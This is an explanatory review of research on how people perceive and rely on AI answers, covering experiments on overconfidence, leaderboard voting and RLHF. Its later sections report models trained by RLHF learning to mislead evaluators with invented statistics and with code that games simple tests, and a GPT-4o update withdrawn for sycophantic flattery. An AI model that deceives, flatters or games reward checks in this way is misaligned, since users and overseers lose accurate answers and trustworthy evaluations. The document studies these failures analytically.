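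Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge whether models' answers were correct. Participants could recognise hard questions but still often accepted wrong answers to them. The researchers found a safe region, where both the model and the person checking it rarely erred, only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check.

The study left out models that reason at length or use tools. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of 2024. The failures had not disappeared, but these examples don't measure how common they were. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested reasoning models more systematically. It changed famous puzzles to make the answers trivial, and the models still failed some of them,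 even when they could solve other problems that needed the same logic.

In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reported that models from several companies still failed elementary tasks, including some about identifying colours. To pass its test, a model has to succeed on repeated attempts and on closely related versions of a task. This is a strict standard, because a model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets ten attempts in a row right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The test is useful to someone who wants to stop checking a model's answers, but a model that fails it may still get most easy questions right.

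Newer models may or may not struggle with the same problems as people, depending on the model and the task. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared small models with human programmers on deliberately confusing code. The reasoning models' accuracy correlated with the humans' at 0.30 to 0.47, while the other models' accuracy showed almost no correlation. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which used South Korea's university entrance exam, also found that the match with students' error rates varied with a model's capability. But *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) argues that human and model difficulty become less alike as reasoning improves, because models increasingly solve problems that people find hard.

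These newer studies provide new data on the models but not on what users expect of them, and users have had several years of practice with chatbots since Vafa and colleagues ran their survey.

### Uneven reliability that users can't see

Even users who don't assume that tasks hard for people are also hard for a model must still find out where the model works. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats this as an economic problem. "Jagged" describes a model that does well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. The paper is purely theoretical, so its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions.

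Gans compares a model's abilities to a bridge. The supports are tasks the model can do. Its answers to tasks between them are guesses based on the nearest supports, so it is least reliable in the middle of a span. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. A benchmark that tests each span once would give short and long spans equal weight, and so make the model look more reliable than it is in use.

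In the full version, tasks lie along a line and the supports are scattered at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. If the nearest supports are at a and b, the expected squared error on a task at x is

(x − a)(b − x) ÷ (b − a)

This is zero at the supports and largest halfway between them. Averaged over the user's tasks, it comes to 1 ÷ (3λ), twice the figure from counting each gap equally. A user who can't see the gaps should adopt the model only if

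q ≥ 1 ÷ (3λ)

where q is the largest average error at which the model is still worth using. A doctor choosing doses would have a much smaller q than someone brainstorming titles.

Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the user still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain why models keep producing surprising failures as their average scores improve. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a span's safety depends on its absolute length, not its length relative to the others. If 4 metres is safe, the unevenness no longer matters.

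The inspection paradox also depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. In practice, people often ask about common subjects, such as country capitals, which training text covers more thoroughly. That would reduce the paradox and could reverse it. Someone with an unusual job may resemble Gans's user more than the average person does.

If users could see where a model is unreliable, even a poor model would be worth having, because they could use it only where it is reliable. Otherwise they have to learn by testing, and how long this takes depends on how many features of a task affect the model's reliability. With a moderately smooth pattern of errors, Gans's formula implies that halving the remaining uncertainty takes about 4 times as many tests if two features matter, and about 64 times as many if ten do. A clerk who puts the same kind of invoice through the same prompt every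 day might quickly learn where the model fails, while someone who asks it about many different subjects could take years.

The theorem sets a maximum on how much uncertainty remains for a user who always tests where she is least sure. This guarantees her a minimum pace of learning but doesn't rule out faster learning, although Gans calls the result a "speed limit". Real users will often learn more slowly because they avoid risky tests.

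This avoidance leads to what Gans calls the "abstention trap". A user who has seen a model fail at arithmetic stops giving it arithmetic, so she never finds out if the next version is excellent at it. Gans assumes in his proof that a new version is never worse at anything, which is optimistic. GPT-5.2, for instance, was less consistent than GPT-5 on the tests of self-agreement. When an update makes a model worse at something, a user who relies on her experience with the old version may trust the new one where she no longer should.

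### When easy mistakes did not matter more

If people judge a task's difficulty for AI by its difficulty for humans, AI mistakes on easy tasks should reduce their reliance on AI more than mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this preregistered prediction in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* and did not confirm it.

In their experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a simple chain of three boxes to a more complicated layout of seven. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, choosing either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule,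 people who care only about their average winnings should bid exactly what they expect the tool to earn them, which is 35 cents if they think it will succeed 70% of the time.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that would match the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less when the tool made more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of the chance they were bidding on fell by 20 cents. They underbid most for the best tool. They may have underbid partly because they were cautious about gambling or about their own skill, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves.

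Participants bid an average of 23 cents after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing errors on hard ones. The estimated difference was about 1 cent after rounding and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). Difficulty also did not matter more when participants saw several errors instead of one.

Anthis and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *alignment*, whether a tool's pattern of errors fits what the user expected, from *clarity*, how sure the user is about what the tool can do. People rely on a calculator without worry, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know exactly what it does. In the experiment, both patterns were easy to spot, partly because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty. Participants may not have minded the tool's failures on easy diagrams as long as they could see them.

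The experiment did not vary clarity, so this explanation remains a guess. Difficulty may also have had an effect too small for the study to detect. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, failing an easy problem lowered expectations of the AI by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. That is equivalent to 2.5 cents of a 50-cent reward, and Anthis and colleagues had designed their study to detect differences of about 5 cents. They found that easy errors lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than hard errors did (p = 0.036), and that people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. They found the second pattern by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs a separate test.

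Average bids could also hide some learning. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less on those and more on complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out in the average.

Anthis and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with errors that are harder to predict, such as errors tied to unusual characters in the labels or scattered at random. The experiment would then be closer to using a chatbot that solves one football puzzle and fails the next.

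## How does using AI change people's confidence in their own answers?

In most of the experiments so far, people judged a model's answers as somebody else's work. In practice, people often copy or adapt an answer and submit it as their own, so they have to judge their own work. People who use AI tend to be more confident in the result, and their confidence often increases more than the quality of their work. The harm depends on how often the AI is right, and two of the main sets of experiments deliberately used wrong AI answers.

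### Working with a secretly unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem, as an accountant does with a calculator. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as a "System 3".

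In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

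In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those without it got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was correct, 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, 14 points fewer (the paper's abstract gives 15). The averages for people with the assistant include the questions on which they never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When they consulted the assistant, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

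Average confidence was 65% without the assistant and 77% with it, and it did not fall reliably when more of the assistant's answers were wrong. Because the assistant was wrong about half the time, people who had it got roughly 51% right overall, which makes them overconfident by about 26 points. People without it were already overconfident by about 20 points, so access to AI made an existing problem somewhat worse.

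### Time limits, money and feedback

A 30-second limit per question lowered scores with and without AI, but it did not make people noticeably worse at telling when to follow the assistant. Under the time limit, people who used the assistant at least twice got 71% right when its answers were correct, while people with unlimited time and no AI got 47%. When the assistant's answers were wrong, those assistant users got 12% right.

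In the last experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shaw and Nave always combined the money with the feedback, so we can't tell which helped.

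This table shows the share of questions that people got right in the experiments without a time limit:

| | No AI | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Last experiment, no money or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Last experiment, money and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. The incentives and feedback did make people reject wrong advice more often, but they also made people much better at solving the questions alone. Compared with how people scored alone, wrong advice lowered scores by about 19 points with the incentives and feedback, and by 12 points without them. Both figures are rough because each person in this experiment answered only one question without AI, but they provide no evidence that the harm from wrong advice shrank.

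### Was it unreasonable to follow the assistant?

In the first experiment, a participant who copied every answer from the assistant would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the 46% people scored alone. Participants didn't know how accurate the assistant was, but knowing would have given them little reason to prefer their own judgement. GPT-4o would presumably have been right more often without the instructions to make mistakes.

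This comparison changed when people received money and got feedback as they went along. They scored 64% alone and 63% with the assistant, so advice that was wrong half the time gave them no overall benefit. They still followed most of the wrong answers despite the feedback, which is better evidence of misplaced deference than the first experiment provides.

It is also hard to know how often people really surrendered. Shaw and Nave count every case in which someone followed a wrong answer after consulting the assistant, which people did 73% of the time. But the assistant's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without AI got more than half of the questions wrong, so some participants would have made the same mistake anyway. Others may have reasoned through the explanation carefully and been wrongly convinced by it.

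In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

### Saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In each of five experiments, only some participants had access to AI advice. A blank, an "I don't know" or random typing counted as declining, while a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

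The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. In the first experiment (1a), participants could query the model live, but about 10% of requests failed. Later participants saw stored answers from that experiment. In the last experiment (4), the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

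In three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
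| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People given AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", even when they had not asked for the advice. They attempted more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that they would have got right by themselves.

Experiment 2 also measured confidence. Among participants with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The people without AI got 28% of the questions right, so their average confidence almost exactly matched their accuracy. The people with AI got 10% right, so they were overconfident by about 66 points. This effect is far larger than the one Shaw and Nave found, partly because the advice was wrong almost always instead of half the time.

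Fewer people declined to answer in that experiment, even without AI, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating encouraged guessing. They dropped the rating from the later experiments, so the confidence result comes from this experiment alone.

### A prediction that failed

When a right answer wins 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering pays only if a person has a better than even chance of being right. The results of experiment 2 imply that people without AI guessed slightly too readily, losing about 7 cents on average over the six questions, and that people with AI lost about 38 cents.

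Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, but less so when AI was available, because a fluent answer would be hard to resist. None of the three experiments supported this. In experiment 3, where participants saw a reminder of the money with every question, the share of declined questions rose by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

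The result also depends on how the effect is measured. When money was at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. The rise with AI is proportionally much larger, so by that measure money worked better when AI was available, the opposite of the prediction. But even with money at stake, people with AI answered more than 90% of the questions.

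In experiment 3, money led people to ask for the advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more questions right. The researchers take this to mean that AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgement more than their ability to use it. That seems plausible, although the researchers did not record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere.

### What wrong advice can show

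If the advice had been good, a drop in "I don't know" answers would have been a benefit, because someone who couldn't remember the colour of a uniform could have learned it from the model. But the questions were chosen because the model gets them wrong, so participants could hardly have gained any knowledge from its advice. The remaining explanation for the drop is that they had an answer to defer to.

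The same choice means the experiments can't be used to estimate how much harm AI does on average, because the low scores mainly reflect the model's error rate. Only two of the 18 stored answers, a green turtle and a white uniform, match the researchers' list of acceptable answers. A participant who copied every answer would have got about 11% right, close to what participants scored when no money was at stake.

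Copying from a better model would have had the opposite result. In July 2026, the researchers put the same six questions to several newer models. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an acceptable answer to five, according to the researchers' answer key. A person who copied either model would have got 83% right, about three times the score of people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' behaviour cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants hadn't been told that, and anyone who had used a good chatbot to settle questions about films had some reason to believe an ordinary-looking answer from an AI. Average confidence of 76 still seems high for an unchecked answer about an obscure detail. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether people would say "I don't know" more often if they knew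 the model's error rate, or how they behave when the advice is usually right.

### Overestimating a score achieved with AI

A third group of researchers used unmodified ChatGPT. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants had to send GPT-4o at least one message about each question, and afterwards they estimated how many they had got right.

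| | Questions right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI, in an earlier study | 9.5 |
| People with ChatGPT | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone, average of 100 runs | 13.7 |
| What people with ChatGPT thought they had scored | 16.5 |

ChatGPT apparently helped people a great deal, but they still overestimated their score by 3.5 points. They were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82% in right answers and 77% in wrong ones. Their AUC, which measures how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, only slightly better than that of readers who judged models' answers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

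Much of the overestimation may come from misjudging ChatGPT. After the test, participants thought it would get 17 or 18 questions right on its own, roughly four more than it did. Anyone who believes this and mostly copies its answers will expect a similar score. Participants also seem to have overrated themselves, since on average they thought they would have got 11.6 right without AI, about two more than people in the earlier study got.

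People who reported more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (correlation 0.21). Knowing how a language model works in general is little help in identifying which logic questions it gets wrong, and it may make people more confident that they can.

People who do badly on a test usually overestimate their scores the most, which is called the *Dunning–Kruger effect*. In a statistical model that Fernandes and colleagues fitted to the data, this effect disappeared among people using AI. One likely reason is that ChatGPT made people's scores more alike, with nearly half of participants scoring 14 or 15 out of 20. On average, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by more than the highest-scoring group (4.5 points compared with 1.7), but high scorers have less room to overestimate, since someone who scores 16 can't overestimate by more than 4.

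Comparing participants with people from an earlier study is a weakness because the two groups could have differed in other ways. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 452 people, which included a group without AI and paid participants for assessing themselves accurately. The results showed the same pattern.

### Developers who felt faster

Unlike logic tests, most work has no answer key, and people often judge AI by how much time it seems to save. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared this impression with measured times. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a virtual coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When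 AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the leading tools of the time.

Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. Experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively, so the developers' error can't come only from the experience of using the tool. The developers also did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so to judge the time saved they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

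Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that the slowdown would occur in other settings. These developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add, and fewer than half had used Cursor before.

The slowdown result is also out of date. In a larger METR experiment with newer tools, which began in August 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero (METR, 2026). METR considers these data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for this reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks developers are likely to be faster now than in early 2025, but cannot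 say by how much.

This argument gives some weight to developers' expectations, which had been badly wrong in the original trial. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers some support for doing so. It reanalysed the new data and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. So the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help (discrimination, in the terms used for confidence ratings), even if they overestimated how much (poor calibration).

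Self-reported gains from AI have grown much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

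### Does AI weaken self-assessment?

Some researchers go further and claim that using AI damages people's ability to judge themselves. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that heavy or unreflective use "erodes" self-monitoring and confidence calibration. It suggests that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their thinking. This could explain why the film questions no longer felt hard to people who had an answer in front of them.

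But erosion happens over time, and the experiments on reasoning problems, film questions and logic tests measured confidence during or just after a single session. They showed that people misjudge work they do with AI, though they did not test whether people become worse at judging work they do without it. A review designed to collect negative effects is also likely to give an unbalanced picture.

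The closest evidence of a lasting effect comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues, described in Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). People's confidence in their own judgements moved towards an AI's expressed confidence, and it stayed higher after they stopped using a confident AI. Feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it. This is far from showing that years of use would do harm.

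Overconfidence can also make people use AI too little. Koch cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. In the logic test, by contrast, people probably felt capable because they had ChatGPT's help.

People can be right to defer to an AI and still misjudge how well they did. People in the logic test were better off using ChatGPT than working alone, and those who copied its answers faithfully did slightly better than the average participant. They thought they had three or four wrong answers when they had seven. This matters little if nothing depends on the score, but people who underestimate their errors will also underestimate how much checking their work needs. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

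## What happens when people's impressions are used to rank and train models?

AI companies collect votes, ratings and satisfaction surveys, and use them to compare models and train new ones. A user who mistakes a bad answer for a good one and clicks thumbs-up can therefore influence how later models behave. This feedback measures perceived competence, and is a good guide to demonstrated competence only where people can tell good answers from bad ones. Readers of exam and trivia answers did only slightly better than chance at telling them apart.

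### From votes to a leaderboard

The best-known ranking by votes is Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. Each model gets a strength, β, and

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

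Software finds the strength, β, for each model that best fits all the votes. Two equally strong models each win half of their contests against each other, and a model whose β is higher by 1 wins about 73%.

Anything that wins votes raises β, including length and neat formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, therefore introduced *style control*, which adds a term for style:

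probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly voters favour that style. For length, z is a rescaled version of

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Headers, bold text and lists each get their own z and γ.

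Length had by far the largest γ, at 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the formatting features. If the rescaling expresses z in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. That is a small advantage in a single vote, but it can matter a lot when many models have similar scores. Five models shared sixth place before the adjustment, and it spread them from fourth place to eighteenth:

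| Model | Rank by votes | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first, so its lead did not depend on the style features that LMSYS measured.

Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may be better, for instance because they explain their reasoning, in which case the adjustment takes away credit the model deserves. Style control also misses any feature that nobody has thought to count. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the features counted, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search answers differently, so the site went back to unadjusted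 scores for search in August 2025. In May 2026 it corrected for voters in a new kind of contest who favoured whichever answer was on the left.

None of these corrections accounts for whether an answer is true. If an answer of ordinary length and formatting wins votes because of an invented statistic, those votes still count toward the model's ranking.

### Rating a model or its reputation

Hiding the models' names removes another influence on ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 Americans each worked with one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Each participant first read a page giving a model's name and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they would use, another third about a better one from the same family (the "oversold" group), and the rest about a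 worse one (the "undersold" group). Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might have read that it was GPT-5.

Participants used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny phrases, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. They rated the model before and after the tasks. These are the average ratings before they had used it:

| | Oversold | Accurate description | Undersold | Oversold vs undersold, in standard deviations |
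|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and easy to use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 |
| Intelligent (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 |

The initial gap in ratings shows only that people believed what they had read. After the tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised its own, but the gap did not fully close. The paper's main text doesn't give the size of the remaining gap. Any remaining gap is striking because two thirds of the oversold group had used the weakest model in its family, while two thirds of the undersold group had used the strongest. If the ratings had followed the models' ability, the undersold group's final ratings should have been higher.

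The quality of people's work, which GPT-5 graded, depended on the model they had used (a rise of 0.44 standard deviations for each step up in the family). The description had no detectable effect on it. People's ratings, however, changed for other reasons. This table shows how strongly each factor predicted the change, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
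|---|---|---|
| Quality of the person's work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Morabito and colleagues conclude that ratings reflect expectations more than performance, but their comparison probably understates the effect of performance. Someone who expected a lot and got little will both report that the model fell short and rate it lower, so the two measures overlap. The quality grades were also noisy. GPT-5's grades had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better, and such noise makes a relationship look weaker than it is.

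The researchers extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, but it seems to apply better to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a product, where people know which model they are using. Arena hides model names and filters out votes when an answer shows which model wrote it, although regular visitors may recognise some models by their style.

### How ratings become a reward

Developers also use people's judgements to train models, in a process called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It usually works like this:

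1. People compare or rate a model's answers.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these judgements.
3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them.
4. Training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Training uses a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer. But the reward model learns from people's mistakes as well as their good judgement. If people often approve of wrong answers that come with confident arguments, the reward model will give such answers high scores, and the language model will learn to write more of them, even if nobody intended to build a misleading model.

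### An experiment on misleading answers

To test whether this happens, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared two small models before and after this kind of training. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to judge each reading answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people could not read in that time. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

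The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. Training barely improved the accuracy of the answers, but it made people much worse at judging them:

| | Judgements that were wrong, before → after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
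| Reading, Arena votes | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Random guessing between two options would have been wrong half the time, so 59% is worse than guessing. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading answers and spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before, so they were not making less effort.

The trained reading model had become better at defending wrong answers. In one case it invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set and was easier to recognise as wrong.

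The programming result is less surprising given how the model was trained. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated how evaluators checked programs, but it also directly rewarded the model for passing simple tests.

### What a later check found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward model never received the passage, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. During training, the language model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, which was too little to answer the question in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could raise its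 score mainly by becoming more persuasive.

The three researchers repeated the training with Arena votes, but gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passages.

Wen and his co-authors told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real evaluators don't have time to check long texts. This is a fair reason to limit the reward model, since many people who rate a chatbot's answer have nothing to check it against. It is a much less convincing reason to hide most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question. The original paper doesn't mention that either model's information was limited.

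The people in the original experiment did approve more wrong answers, and the later check didn't repeat that part. It also didn't fully retest the other reading setup or the programming task, though it found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short too. So the experiment shows that training can produce misleading answers when neither the model nor its judge can see the truth. It is poor evidence that ordinary training does so, and the error rates in the table are probably higher than a well-run system would produce. Both models were also tiny by current standards.

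### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar happened in April 2025 in a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

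OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users tend to like agreeable answers, so rewarding their clicks probably made the problem worse. How much the clicks contributed is unknown, because the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

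OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy when it evaluated the update before release. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user test could hardly have caught the problem, because if training makes a model more pleasing, asking users whether they are pleased will make the change look like an improvement. The model also failed to meet a written standard that OpenAI already had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had a whole section against sycophancy.

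Chandna and colleagues accept that this kind of training has made real products misleading, but they distinguish between ratings from users and ratings from hired annotators. Users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, and may reward whatever makes them feel good. Hired annotators follow instructions and rate answers to strangers' questions, so they have less reason to reward flattery, though they may still miss factual errors.

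### What preferences get right

People's preferences still have some value. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. People can also often judge whether an answer is clear, relevant and in the format they asked for. For some tasks, such as writing a wedding toast, the quality of the answer depends mostly on whether readers like it.

The experiment by Morabito and colleagues also offers some support for leaderboards. The researchers used public rankings, including Arena's, to order the models in each family, and people produced better work with the higher-ranked ones. However, the models differed widely in ability (GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 were released nearly three years apart), so this doesn't show that votes can distinguish between two models of similar ability.

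Rewarding models for correct answers instead of approval also reduces the problem. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The method works wherever software can check an answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to use for legal advice or a history essay, where developers may have to pay experts to check each answer.

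Arena has tried to get closer to expert judgement by choosing harder questions. In November 2025 it introduced a separate ranking based on the 5.5% of requests that call for the most specific knowledge and careful reasoning. People who ask such questions probably know more about the subject than the average visitor, but Arena doesn't verify that these voters are experts.

Replacing the voters with software doesn't solve the problem by itself. Since July 2026, Arena has also used a reward model trained on its users' votes to estimate scores for new models. This is faster, but the reward model is likely to miss whatever the voters missed. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of AI judges, found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures.

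### Reporting both kinds of quality

An evaluation can report what people thought of the answers alongside how many were right. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. People say which answers they would accept, and experts then check them all:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people accepted | 72 | 83 |
| Answers that were right | 70 | 62 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 9 of 30 (30%) | 25 of 38 (66%) |

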